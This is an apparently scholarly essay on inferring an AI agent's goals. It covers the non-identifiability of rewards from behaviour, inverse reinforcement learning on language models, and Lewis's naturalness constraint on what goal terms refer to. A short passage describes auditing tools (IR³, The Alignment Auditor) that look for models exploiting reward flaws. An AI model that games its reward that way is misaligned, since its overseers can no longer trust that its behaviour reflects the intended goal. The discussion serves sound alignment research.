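| Rational, but confused by yellow diamonds | 1 for keeping a diamond, −1 for keeping a ruby | a mistake |
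| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the machine does, 0 for anything else | what it wanted |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the machine does, 0 for anything else | against its wishes, like everything it does |
| Indifferent: produces this behaviour for any reward | 0 for everything | neither good nor bad for it |
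| The planner in the top row, reversed | −1 for keeping a diamond, 1 for keeping a ruby | its only success |

The greedy planner is also fully rational for its reward, since no other behaviour could earn more, even in the long run. Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs degenerate. More generally, they prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because an indifferent planner can reproduce whatever the agent does there.

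Scientists normally prefer the simplest hypothesis, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested that remedy, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits, a few extra lines will run the planner on the reward to get the behaviour, and a few more will turn that behaviour into a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the sorter wants diamonds or wants to be rid of them.

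These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that for humans the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weaker for a machine with one simple fault, like the sorter, but the result about reversed rewards still applies.

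Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what someone wants must share "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply. One such assumption is Lewis's rationalization principle, which says that the beliefs and desires we attribute to an agent should give it good reason to act as it does. This excludes the anti-greedy planner, which always does what it has most reason not to do. However, it allows an agent that wants only to do whatever it does, and one that values everything equally, since neither ever has a better option. Naturalness counts against the first desire, which is as complicated as the behaviour itself, but not against valuing everything equally.

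### Differences between rewards that can matter later

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if we assume that the agent is rational and we know what its actions lead to. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy and suggests choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

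Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much different kinds of data leave open. Their reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) depends on the current state, the action and the state that results. Four kinds of change to it leave the best behaviour the same in the environment where we watched the agent:

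| Change to the reward | Best behaviour if actions come to have different results |
|---|---|
| Multiplying it by a positive number | the same |
| Potential shaping | the same |
| Moving reward between an action's possible results, with the average unchanged | may differ |
| Changing how much worse the rejected actions are | may differ |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 while a machine holds a drill and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward for picking up the drill, and subtracts 1 for every later step of holding it and 10 for putting it down. If the machine keeps the drill for ever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If it puts the drill down at the next step, the discounted penalty is 0.9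 × 10 = 9. The penalties cancel the bonus either way, so someone who noticed only the bonus would wrongly conclude that the machine wanted drills.

Moving reward between results is more dangerous. Suppose a lever produces a diamond half the time and a ruby half the time, and the machine could instead take a safe option worth 3. One reward function gives 10 for the diamond and nothing for the ruby, and another does the opposite. Pulling the lever is worth 5 on average under both, so the machine pulls it. In a new factory where the lever always produces diamonds, pulling it is worth 10 under the first reward function and nothing under the second. As in Lewis's proof, behaviour fixes only an average. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose results have changed, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can give that action any expected value in the new one.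 The proof requires rewards that depend on results, as rewards for making diamonds naturally do.

Imperfect agents can reveal more. If an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and we know the exact mathematical relationship, the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse the agent considers it than the best action. This removes the ambiguity in the bottom row of the table, but not the one about results. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve that ambiguity. For example, in a factory where the lever produced diamonds three times out of four, we could distinguish the two rewards above, because the lever would be worth 7.5 under one and 2.5 under the other. But this works only if we are right about how the agent makes mistakes, which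 Armstrong and Mindermann show we cannot learn from behaviour alone.

### Recovering rewards from language models

Several groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. They paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic outputs from before its training, and fitted a linear function of the base model's internal representations that scored the non-toxic outputs higher.

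The recovered rewards identified toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives 85% as the best result. In a simpler demonstration with sentences of the form "The … is …", the recovered reward's ranking of the samples agreed only moderately with the true ranking (Kendall correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement).

These results are weaker evidence about the models' goals than they may seem. The researchers sorted the outputs by toxicity before fitting the reward, so the method was given the distinction it was supposed to recover. The recovered rewards also classified text slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the original reward, so they are good detectors of toxicity but not copies of the reward that trained the models. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

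In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, and check whether it narrows as they add more pairs of outputs. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts to detect reward models that rely on shortcuts, since these stay confident when a sound model should become less certain. Finally, they retrain the original model with the inferred reward, and report that toxicity falls about as much as with the true one.

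This is an improvement over a single confident guess. But the distribution covers only linear functions of features chosen in advance, assumes that the model prefers outputs with higher rewards, and never includes Armstrong and Mindermann's alternative planners. More data will usually narrow such a distribution even if it leaves out the true goal.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, recover rewards as readable code. A language model proposes programs that score behaviour, and an evolutionary search looks for ones that explain an expert's actions. They report accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid worlds and tasks on Android phones. A person can check such a program. A language model is also unlikely to propose "whatever the agent does" as a goal, so the vocabulary of the code serves partly as a normative assumption. If an agent's goal could not be expressed briefly in that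 vocabulary, the search might return a readable approximation that fails in new situations.

We can always find a reward that fits an agent's behaviour if our requirements are weak enough. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the logarithm of the probability a fine-tuned model gives each token (a word or part of a word) equals a reward plus a potential-shaping term. This result is useful for further training. But every language model assigns such probabilities, and a reward that is high for whatever the model is likely to write closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. Finding a reward that fits therefore does not show that the model represents a goal, though on some views a goal is only a useful description of behaviour.

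### Looking inside the agent

The simplicity proof compares programs only by their length and the behaviour they produce. It leaves out how the agent produces that behaviour, which an inspector may be able to examine. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where examining this could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence.

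If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants money. If the procedure estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. However, this inference works only if the variables in her procedure mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and a network's activations don't have names.

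Inspecting the sorting machine's internals could still settle some questions about it. If its internal state is the same for a yellow diamond as for a ruby, but different for a colourless diamond, it probably fails to recognise the yellow diamond as a diamond. If it represents yellow and colourless diamonds alike but gives the yellow ones a low score because of their colour, it seems not to want them. If it has no scores and only a list of responses, the indifferent pair may describe it best. Inspection can also reveal more than one candidate, as it did with the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic had learned different things.

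*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward network from a model's behaviour, then uses interpretability to search that network for features associated with exploiting flaws in the reward. This can expose a suspicious pattern in the recovered reward, but to learn whether the model itself uses such a feature, an inspector would have to find it in the model and intervene on it.

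Inspecting a machine's internals leaves other questions open. A machine that picks the action with the highest reward may have the same circuit as one that picks the action with the lowest penalty, so the sign of an internal score does not show whether the machine seeks diamonds or avoids them. Lewis's rationalization principle settles this because it includes the idea that a desire for something tends to bring it about.

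The sealed vault case is harder. Suppose an inspector finds one internal state that is active whenever the machine sees a diamond, grips one or predicts that one will drop into the vault, and that raises the score of pressing the button. Interpretation B still fits this finding if the state represents diamonds in view and rubies in the vault. To reject B, we have to assume that a state the machine uses in the same way throughout also represents the same thing throughout. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a preference for uniform over disjunctive content, and Lewis introduced naturalness to justify such preferences.

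## Lewis's naturalness constraint on reference

A preference for uniform content needs a standard of uniformity that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Putnam's example of cats and cherries showed that a single word in one language may need a list of cases to define it in another. Lewis answered that some ways of classifying things are better than others, whatever words anyone has, because they match real similarities between things.

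### Natural properties

In one sense of "property", there is a property for every class of possible things, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, so sharing a property need not make them alike. Lewis wrote, "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). He therefore singled out a small minority of properties as perfectly natural. Things that share one of these resemble each other in some respect. He expected physicists to discover which properties are perfectly natural, and his examples included mass and electric charge.

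Diamond is not as basic as mass or charge, so Lewis also needed degrees of naturalness. He suggested that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects it to the perfectly natural ones. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* makes this more exact by using a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, and whose other words are all logical, such as "and", "not", "every" and "is the same as". A formula of this language defines a property if, in every possible situation, exactly the things with the property satisfy the formula. A property *P* is more natural the smaller ℓ(*P*) is, where ℓ(*P*) is the length of the shortest formula that defines *P*. For example, if we measure length by counting connectives, and if positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then the property of having both has length 1, because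 its definition uses one "and".

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) ranked some classes by how natural they are. The silver things rank above the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. "Grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, applies in one version to green things that someone has observed and blue things that nobody has. Even the grue things are a far more natural class than most, because most classes group things by no principle at all.

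Single objects differ in the same way. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* compares Lewis's cat, Bruce, with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemical make-up of the matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, but nothing in particular changes at the edge of the chunk.

### Trading fit against eligibility

Eligibility is how good a candidate for reference something is, apart from fit, and for Lewis it depends on naturalness. He took the idea from the philosopher Gary Merrill, who was not a realist but had recommended it to realists as a reply to Putnam. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride 2019) quotes a 1978 letter in which Lewis told Merrill that he liked the reply.

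In Merrill's version, a class is either eligible or not. Lewis thought any sharp line would be in the wrong place. If only perfectly natural properties were eligible, "cat" could not refer to cats. If every property with a finite definition were eligible, far too many gruesome ones would qualify. So he made eligibility a matter of degree and weighed it against fit. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances the two.

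Lewis did not write this as a formula, but we can. Let *I*(*t*) be what interpretation *I* assigns to the term *t*, and let *F*(*I*) measure how well *I* fits what the speakers or the system say, do and infer. The correct interpretation is then the one with the highest value of

*F*(*I*) − λ × Σ ℓ(*I*(*t*)), summed over all terms *t*.

The sum measures how ineligible the whole interpretation is, and the positive number λ says how much fit a unit of length is worth.

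The rule explains why people had a word for cats long before they had words for the properties of quarks. Those properties are much more natural than being a cat, but assigning them to any word of medieval English would have made what its speakers said nonsensical.

Lewis left much of this open. He told the philosopher Paul Teller in a letter of 1983 that he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions to offer, so he had no official measure of ℓ. Adding up the lengths is also a proposal from *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, which shows why something of the kind is necessary. Suppose that three interpretations differ only over "rock", "tree" and "human", and that we can rank their candidates for each word but cannot say how far apart they are:

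| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's candidate | B's candidate | C's candidate |
| "tree" | B's candidate | C's candidate | A's candidate |
| "human" | C's candidate | A's candidate | B's candidate |

Interpretation A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. So ranking individual properties by naturalness need not give us a ranking of whole interpretations. Comparing total definition lengths always does, if we allow ties.

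Lewis said about λ only that the terms of trade are vague. He accepted that this would lead to some indeterminacy of reference, and thought that a sensible realist would not demand more determinacy.

### A permuted interpretation

Suppose the shortest definition of "is a diamond" on the ordinary interpretation *I* has *n* symbols. On the permuted interpretation *J*, the predicate is true of exactly those things that are proxies of diamonds. We can define this by applying the old definition to "the thing whose proxy is *x*" instead of to *x*. That adds at least one symbol, so the new definition has at least *n* + 1. A two-place predicate such as "is heavier than" needs the addition twice. The following totals use invented lengths for three predicates.

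| Predicate | Length under *I* | Length under *J* |
|---|---|---|
| "is a diamond" | 30 | at least 31 |
| "is a stone" | 20 | at least 21 |
| "is heavier than" | 5 | at least 7 |
| Total | 55 | at least 59 |

The two interpretations fit equally well, since every sentence keeps its truth condition. *I* is therefore better by at least 4λ, however small λ is. The real margin should be much larger, because the permutation is not itself a fundamental relation and we would have to define it too.

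The symmetry Putnam saw between our meanings and the permuted ones no longer matters, because we measure the length of every definition in the same language, and the world's natural properties determine that language.

The last column gives the lengths of the only definitions we know how to write, and shorter ones may exist. In the earlier example with three things, "is a diamond" was true only of the ruby under *J*, and "ruby" may be as easy to define as "diamond". But "is a stone" was then true of the ruby and the coin, which have little in common. A permutation that shortens one word's definition will usually lengthen others, which is another reason to look at the total length, though Lewis did not prove that the total always goes up.

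Naturalness is less effective at ruling out Quine's original candidates than at ruling out permutations. Lewis said in a footnote that rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts and the scattered whole made up of all rabbits seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all. So on his own account, "gavagai" may remain indeterminate even if naturalness rules out permutations.

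### Gold and fool's gold

Naturalness can also outweigh a difference in fit. Suppose people have called 100 nuggets "gold", of which 95 were gold and 5 were fool's gold. They were right 95 times if "gold" refers to gold, and all 100 times if it refers to gold-or-fool's-gold. Suppose also that the definition of gold has length 10 and that of fool's gold has length 18, so the disjunction has length 29, counting one for "or". If each correct use adds one unit of fit, gold scores 95 − 10λ and the disjunction scores 100 − 29λ. Gold scores higher if λ is greater than 5/19, or about 0.26.

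With 50 nuggets of each kind, gold would win only if λ were greater than about 2.6. Suppose that the vague terms of trade allow any value between 1 and 2. Gold then wins in the first case, and the disjunction wins in the second. If 30 of the nuggets were fool's gold, the deciding value would be about 1.6, and there would be no fact as to which of the two "gold" referred to. (Real speakers also give evidence in other ways. If they take back the word when an assayer tells them what a nugget is made of, gold fits their use better than the count suggests.)

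The first case matters because it allows for mistakes. If an agent's internal state responds to diamonds and occasionally to a glass replica, "diamond or glass replica" fits every response. Under Lewis's rule, the state can still refer to diamonds, with the responses to replicas counted as errors.

### Plus and quus

Any definition of quus along Kripke's lines contains a definition of plus, with a condition and an alternative added. Plus and quus fit the woman's past sums equally well, so she means plus because its definition is shorter. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction" than adding. He defended what he called the naive answer to Kripke's sceptic, which is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and nothing in the person amounts to an intention to change. That answer requires a fact about which continuation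 counts as the same, and naturalness is meant to provide one. A philosophy student who has read Kripke can still intend to quadd for an afternoon, because quus is then a better fit than plus by enough to outweigh its longer definition.

The rule also helps with the language models that add short numbers well but fail on long ones. A model like this is computing some other function faultlessly only if that function matches all its wrong answers. If those answers follow no pattern, the function's definition will be very long, so the rule will normally favour plus and count the wrong answers as mistakes. This conclusion is less certain if the wrong answers follow a simple pattern, such as always dropping the last carry, or if they greatly outnumber the right ones.

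Lewis later applied a similar idea to sentences too long for anyone to use. Schwarz (2006) explains in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* that, for Lewis, the use of shorter sentences fixes their meanings, and the most natural rules that yield those meanings then determine what the longer ones mean.

### False ideal theories and perverse desires

Ineligibility can count against an interpretation that makes Putnam's ideal theory true. If no reasonably natural interpretation makes every sentence true, the best interpretation may make some of them false. The agent tricked into believing that its safe holds a diamond has a theory that is true only if "is a diamond" applies to a coin. If the agent also applied the word correctly to many real diamonds, the predicate would have to cover diamonds and that one coin. It is better to interpret the one sentence as false and say that the agent is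 wrong.

Similar reasoning applies to perfect forgeries. The things that would pass every test for diamond are the diamonds and any fakes that no test could expose, and these may have no structure in common. If the gain in naturalness outweighs the loss of fit, the agent's goal is about diamonds, and a forgery does not satisfy it.

Putnam could still reply that the naturalness constraint is just more theory. Lewis thought this reply relies on the assumption that we decide how reference works. If we did, any constraint would be one more thing we say. He concluded that "Referring isn't just something we do", and that reference also depends on how suitable the referent is. According to Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, the philosopher Barry Taylor persuaded Lewis in 1989 that nothing he could say would force Putnam to give in, and Lewis later described the result as a draw that left him free to go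 on as before.

For desires, the constraint works through the principle of charity. In the sealed vault case, the constraint favours reading the internal state as representing diamonds everywhere, because "diamond in view or ruby in the vault" has the same form as "grue". But it does not exclude desires that are simple but perverse. Schwarz illustrates this with Lewis's example of wanting a saucer of mud, which is a bizarre basic desire even though a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup.

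### The link with laws of nature

Lewis had several uses for natural properties besides answering Putnam, which matters because a constraint introduced only for that purpose would be suspect. The closest parallel is his account of laws of nature, which distinguishes laws from accidental regularities. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities that belong to the best system of truths about the world, the one that best combines simplicity with information.

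But how simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Take any system *S*, and introduce a predicate *F* that applies to everything in worlds where *S* is true and to nothing in any other world. The single axiom "Everything is *F*" then has the same content as *S*. If every system can be stated this simply, adding truths to a system never makes it less simple, so the best system would contain every truth and every regularity would be a law. Lewis avoided this result by requiring that the axioms use only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

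*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* connects this with reference. In 1975, Lewis held that the correct account of what the parts of sentences mean is just the best one by our usual standards, but he worried that those standards were not objective. His later account of laws gave him an objective standard of simplicity. An interpretation is a theory with an axiom for each word, and the length of each axiom depends mainly on how hard it is to define the word's referent. So if the correct interpretation is the simplest one that fits, it will also be the most eligible. Williams (2007) therefore treats the appeal to eligibility as an immediate consequence of Lewis's view of simplicity, but argues that it can select the wrong interpretation.

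This reading also gives Lewis a reply to Kripke's objection that simplicity is only a guide to what someone means. If simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, that explains why linguists who prefer simple hypotheses arrive at correct interpretations.

Putnam had called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physics already depends on such classes. Physicists were surprised to discover that neutrinos are not all alike. If every class marked a genuine difference, anyone could have known this in advance, since for any two neutrinos there is a class that contains one but not the other.

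I think this is a good defence of natural properties, but it supports their role in reference less directly. Physics may need the distinction between natural and unnatural properties even if words and goals do not depend on it. The argument also needs the premise that an interpretation is correct because it is the best theory. Someone who thinks causal history fixes reference will reject that premise.

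### What Lewis himself held

Many philosophers read Lewis as saying that a predicate means the most natural property that more or less fits its use. Weatherson once read him this way, but in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* he treats "use plus naturalness" as a handy rule of thumb. On his new reading, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, charity requires us to interpret people as reasonable, and what people believe and want determines what their sentences mean. Suppose someone who has seen many green emeralds says "All emeralds are green". The emeralds were also grue, but the evidence doesn't make it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are grue, so we should not interpret the speaker as saying that.

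Weatherson adds that this role may call for a different kind of naturalness from the one that physics discovers. Colours are easy to learn about from examples, though they don't appear in fundamental laws. Being an electron is as natural as a property can be, but we couldn't safely generalise from a few electrons unless we already knew that they form a kind. He allows that which properties we are entitled to generalise could depend partly on how humans actually generalise. This is close to ranking properties by how simple a particular learner finds them.

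Schwarz goes further in *Against Magnetism* (2013), arguing that there is no evidence that Lewis ever thought naturalness directly helps to fix what words mean. In Lewis's main writings on language, meaning rests on conventions about whole sentences. For example, people utter "It's raining" only when they take it to be raining, and everyone expects this of everyone else. There is no separate convention to mean London by "London". In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz also points out that Lewis said he was discussing Putnam's problem on Putnam's terms, and would rather have started with thought than with language.

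Janssen-Lauret and MacBride cite Lewis's letters in reply. In 1988 he called his view "inegalitarian-descriptivist", meaning that words refer to whatever makes our theory true once the gruesome candidates are excluded. In 2001, the year he died, he wrote that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism. Schwarz answers that these remarks are compatible with naturalness playing either a direct role or an indirect one, through thought. He admits that his reading has more trouble with a footnote to a 1993 paper, where Lewis said that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought". Schwarz says he is 80 to 90 per cent confident in his reading.

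The two sides also disagree about quus. *Against Magnetism* denies that Lewis ever ranked the abstract function of addition above quaddition. This is correct about Lewis's wording, since he compared adding and quadding as things a person might intend to do. The distinction matters because it is unclear how to define a function on numbers in terms of mass and charge. Theodore Sider took a further step when he cited the example as a precedent for extending naturalness to logic and mathematics. Still, Lewis did say that instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, which is all he needed to answer the sceptic.

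The historical question is hard to settle, but the rival views have different consequences for goals. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride suggest that conventions fix the truth conditions of sentences, and naturalness then selects referents for the words. If so, naturalness only selects among interpretations that make each sentence true in the same situations, as permuted interpretations do, so it would not affect what a goal requires. If naturalness instead helps fix the content of beliefs and desires, as Weatherson and Schwarz think Lewis held, it can determine whether a perfect forgery or a ruby in a sealed vault would satisfy an agent's goal.

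### Strong and weak magnetism

Chalmers distinguishes two ways in which a term can come to refer to something natural. On strong magnetism, a candidate's naturalness helps make it the referent whether or not the speaker is thinking about naturalness. On weak magnetism, the speaker intends to refer to a natural kind. A prospector who says "By 'gold' I mean whatever kind of stuff most of these nuggets are" excludes fool's gold by that intention, and which kind the word refers to then depends on what most of the nuggets are. Lewis's constraint is a form of strong magnetism, since he insisted that our intentions do not establish it. Chalmers argues against strong magnetism.

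Weak magnetism would require an AI to represent things as being the same kind underneath, and to use that representation to correct its first classifications. Suppose an agent has learned to collect diamonds by their look and hardness, and then discovers that a few of its stones have a different crystal structure from the rest. It should throw those stones out if its goal concerns the kind that most of the samples belong to, and keep them if its goal concerns look and hardness. An inspector could test for this difference, and designers could try to train for it.

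However, weak magnetism cannot answer Putnam's argument by itself. If all of the agent's terms are open to reinterpretation, so is its term for "same kind". Weak magnetism therefore works only if something else has already connected that term with real similarity.

Under strong magnetism, an agent with no notion of a kind could still have a goal about diamonds, provided that diamond was natural enough and fitted the agent's behaviour well enough. But the fact that its goal was about diamonds would not change what the agent did. Suppose that it keeps the odd stones even after it has discovered their structure. Two inspectors who disagreed about strong magnetism could agree on every weight in its network and predict the same collection of stones. The inspector who accepted strong magnetism would say that the agent had made mistakes by the standard of its own goal, and the other would say that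 it had collected exactly what it wanted, but neither view would give the agent a reason to throw the stones out.

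## Objections to naturalness as the fixer of reference

Lewis's rule gives a goal term its intended target only if several assumptions hold, and critics have attacked all of them. The intended interpretation must have shorter definitions than rivals that fit equally well, so ordinary properties must be definable in terms of physics. Naturalness must outweigh small differences in fit without overriding what speakers plainly mean. The world must determine which properties attract reference, because we could always replace a standard we merely chose.

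### Rivals that are just as simple

Williams points out that nothing in Lewis's account guarantees that permuted interpretations need longer definitions, though they normally do. In a universe with two matching halves, everything in one half has an exact twin in the other, and a permuted interpretation can swap each thing with its twin. A thing is a diamond if and only if its twin is, so "is a diamond" is true of the same things after the swap, and its definition gets no longer. Only names change their referents, so "Star" now refers to Star's twin.

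Mathematics has an actual example. Mathematicians introduce *i* as a square root of −1, but −*i* is also a square root of −1. Swapping every complex number *a* + *bi* with *a* − *bi* preserves every truth about addition and multiplication, so simplicity cannot determine which of the two roots "*i*" refers to.

Neither case troubles Williams much. We can accept some indeterminacy in an obscure part of mathematics, and we have good reason to think that our universe is not symmetrical. Even in a symmetrical universe, the word "I" might settle which interpretation is correct, because "the speaker" is simpler than "the speaker's twin" and the rule compares whole interpretations. A goal of making diamonds would be unaffected either way, since the swap does not change which things count as diamonds.

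### An interpretation made of numbers

Putnam's model-theoretic construction does not modify the ordinary interpretation as a permutation does, so its definitions need not be longer. Williams uses it to argue that Lewis's rule could make our words refer to numbers. He calls worlds where this happens Pythagorean, after the Greek school that held that everything is number.

The argument concerns a version of global descriptivism that requires an interpretation to make the speakers' platitudes true. Platitudes are the sentences the speakers find too obvious to question.

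1. The platitudes are consistent, and they do not imply that there are infinitely many things. We can therefore add "There are exactly *n* things", for some suitable number *n*, without contradiction.
2. By the completeness theorem, the enlarged theory has a model with *n* objects. Any *n* objects will do, so let them be the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. "Is a diamond" is now true of certain numbers, and so are other predicates.
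3. Since there are finitely many objects, we can define each predicate by a list: "*x* is 4, or *x* is 19, or …". Let *m* be the total number of connectives in these definitions. Nothing about physics affects *m*.
4. The length of the ordinary interpretation does depend on physics, because Lewis defines everything in terms of the most basic physical properties. Imagine a world exactly like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. Every definition that stopped at quarks in our world has to go a step further in that one, so it gets longer.
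5. We can imagine more layers beneath that one, without limit. In some worlds, then, the ordinary interpretation needs more than *m* connectives.
6. People in those worlds accept the same platitudes as we do, so both interpretations fit equally well. The numerical one has shorter definitions, and Lewis's rule prefers it.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a language has 1,000 one-place predicates and its speakers' platitudes could be true of a billion things. The lists then have at most 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10¹² entries. Suppose also that defining an average predicate in terms of quarks takes 10⁸ connectives, and that each further layer makes definitions ten times as long. Defining the whole language in terms of quarks then takes 10¹¹ connectives. The ordinary interpretation wins if quarks are the lowest layer, but loses if there are two more layers below them, because it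 then needs 10¹³ connectives.

The risk is greatest for a system whose theory can be made true with only a few objects. If an agent's world model needs just 50 objects, a list of at most 50 numbers can specify what each one-place predicate applies to. It would be hard to define "diamond" in terms of quarks with as few connectives as such a list needs.

Williams claims only that the numerical interpretation would beat every sensible one, not that it would be the best of all. He finds even this weaker result incredible. People in a Pythagorean world would behave exactly as we do, in surroundings just like ours down to the quarks, yet their names for each other would not refer to people. Our world might be Pythagorean, since both totals are enormous and nobody knows which is larger. As long as we cannot rule this out, we cannot claim to know what our words refer to.

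### Replies to the Pythagorean argument

Williams reports an objection from Timothy Bays, raised in discussion, that nobody can apply the argument to their own language. The argument needs speakers whose theory allows that there are only finitely many things, but it also uses arithmetic, which implies that there are infinitely many numbers. If speakers accept arithmetic, their theory has no finite model, and if they reject it, they cannot build an interpretation out of numbers. Williams concedes this and adds that the argument may not persuade other people about their own languages either. But he replies that two people who accept arithmetic can still apply the argument to a third person who has no opinion on whether numbers exist.

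An AI could easily be in that third person's position. Its world model might contain tokens for finitely many atoms and nothing that commits it to the existence of numbers, while the engineers who interpret the model accept arithmetic. Bays's objection does not protect the AI's words in that case, even if it protects ours.

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, argues that the comparison is unfair because Lewis measures length from fundamental physical properties, and a list of numbers does not start from those. Drobňák proposes that naturalness can rank candidates only if their definitions use the same fundamental properties and relations. This is a reasonable reading of Lewis, and it excludes numbers, but it may not exclude every rival of this kind, because the objects in the model can be anything. If short physical descriptions could pick out *n* particles,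 for instance by their positions, lists of those particles would work as well as lists of numbers, and further layers need not lengthen them.

A more direct reply is to require that an interpretation also fit the causal links between a system's states and the things that trigger them. The numerical interpretation then fits very badly, because the number 19 makes the platitudes true but does not reflect light into a camera or jam a gripper. This reply abandons Lewis's view that naturalness is the only constraint from outside the speakers' theory, but a designer doesn't need to defend that view.

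Lewis's own theory of language may also escape Williams's argument. It starts from conventions that link whole sentences to beliefs, and Williams does not claim to have refuted it, although he is not sure that it avoids similar arguments. However, it takes the contents of beliefs as given, so it cannot explain what a machine's internal states refer to if those states are the machine's beliefs. Global descriptivism, the theory that Williams's argument attacks, does not have this limitation. Williams suggests that one could apply it to a language of thought, using the sentences that a thinker stably believes in place of the platitudes. It is therefore easier to apply to an AI's world model than Lewis's theory is.

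### A settled but wrong target

It can be worse for a term in an agent's goal to refer to the wrong thing than for its reference to be unsettled. Suppose the facts leave open whether an agent's term "diamond" refers to diamond or to carbon in any form. Diamonds are carbon, so an agent that makes them succeeds to some extent on both readings, and its designers can still settle the reference in favour of diamond. Now suppose the term definitely refers to carbon. Soot then satisfies the goal as well as diamonds do, and is much easier to make. Designers who insisted that the agent really wanted diamonds would be mistaken, and further investigation would confirm this.

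If "diamond" refers to numbers, the goal gives the agent no guidance. On the simplest version of this interpretation, "diamond" is true of a fixed list of numbers, so there are equally many "diamonds" whatever the agent does, and every action has the same expected value.

None of this by itself changes what the agent does, but it matters when someone relies on the facts about reference. Engineers might build a second machine to bring about whatever the first one's goal refers to, or train an agent to correct its behaviour once it learns what its goal term means. An agent trained this way would have a reason to switch to soot if the term definitely referred to carbon, and some reason to consult its designers if the term were indeterminate.

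### Ordinary properties without definitions

Lewis's measure assumes that ordinary properties have definitions, however long, in terms of physics. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, admits having no idea what such a definition would be for shoes, string or sealing wax. Diamond is easier to define physically, but nobody could begin to write a physical definition of human welfare.

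If welfare has no finite definition, its length ℓ is infinite, and any interpretation that assigns welfare to a term has an infinite penalty. An interpretation with only finite definitions, such as the numerical one, would then rank higher however badly it fitted. If none of the candidates had a finite definition, the rule could not rank them.

One repair is to allow perfectly natural properties above the level of physics. Its supporters argue that chemistry, biology and geology also have laws, causes and real similarities. If being carbon were perfectly natural, extra layers beneath the quarks would not lengthen the definition of diamond, and the Pythagorean argument would fail.

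But Williams sees problems with this repair. If biology supplies natural properties, psychology may supply them too, and these might include belief, desire or even reference, which would make the theory circular. Followers of Lewis also expect natural properties to vary independently, yet it seems impossible for two things to match in every physical respect and differ chemically. Biological kinds have blurred boundaries, so treating them as fundamental might make the world itself vague. Even with the vocabulary of all the sciences, it is unclear how to define an artefact such as a shoe or an ethical word such as "cruel". The repair would therefore help much more with a machine whose goal is to make diamonds than with one whose goal is human welfare.

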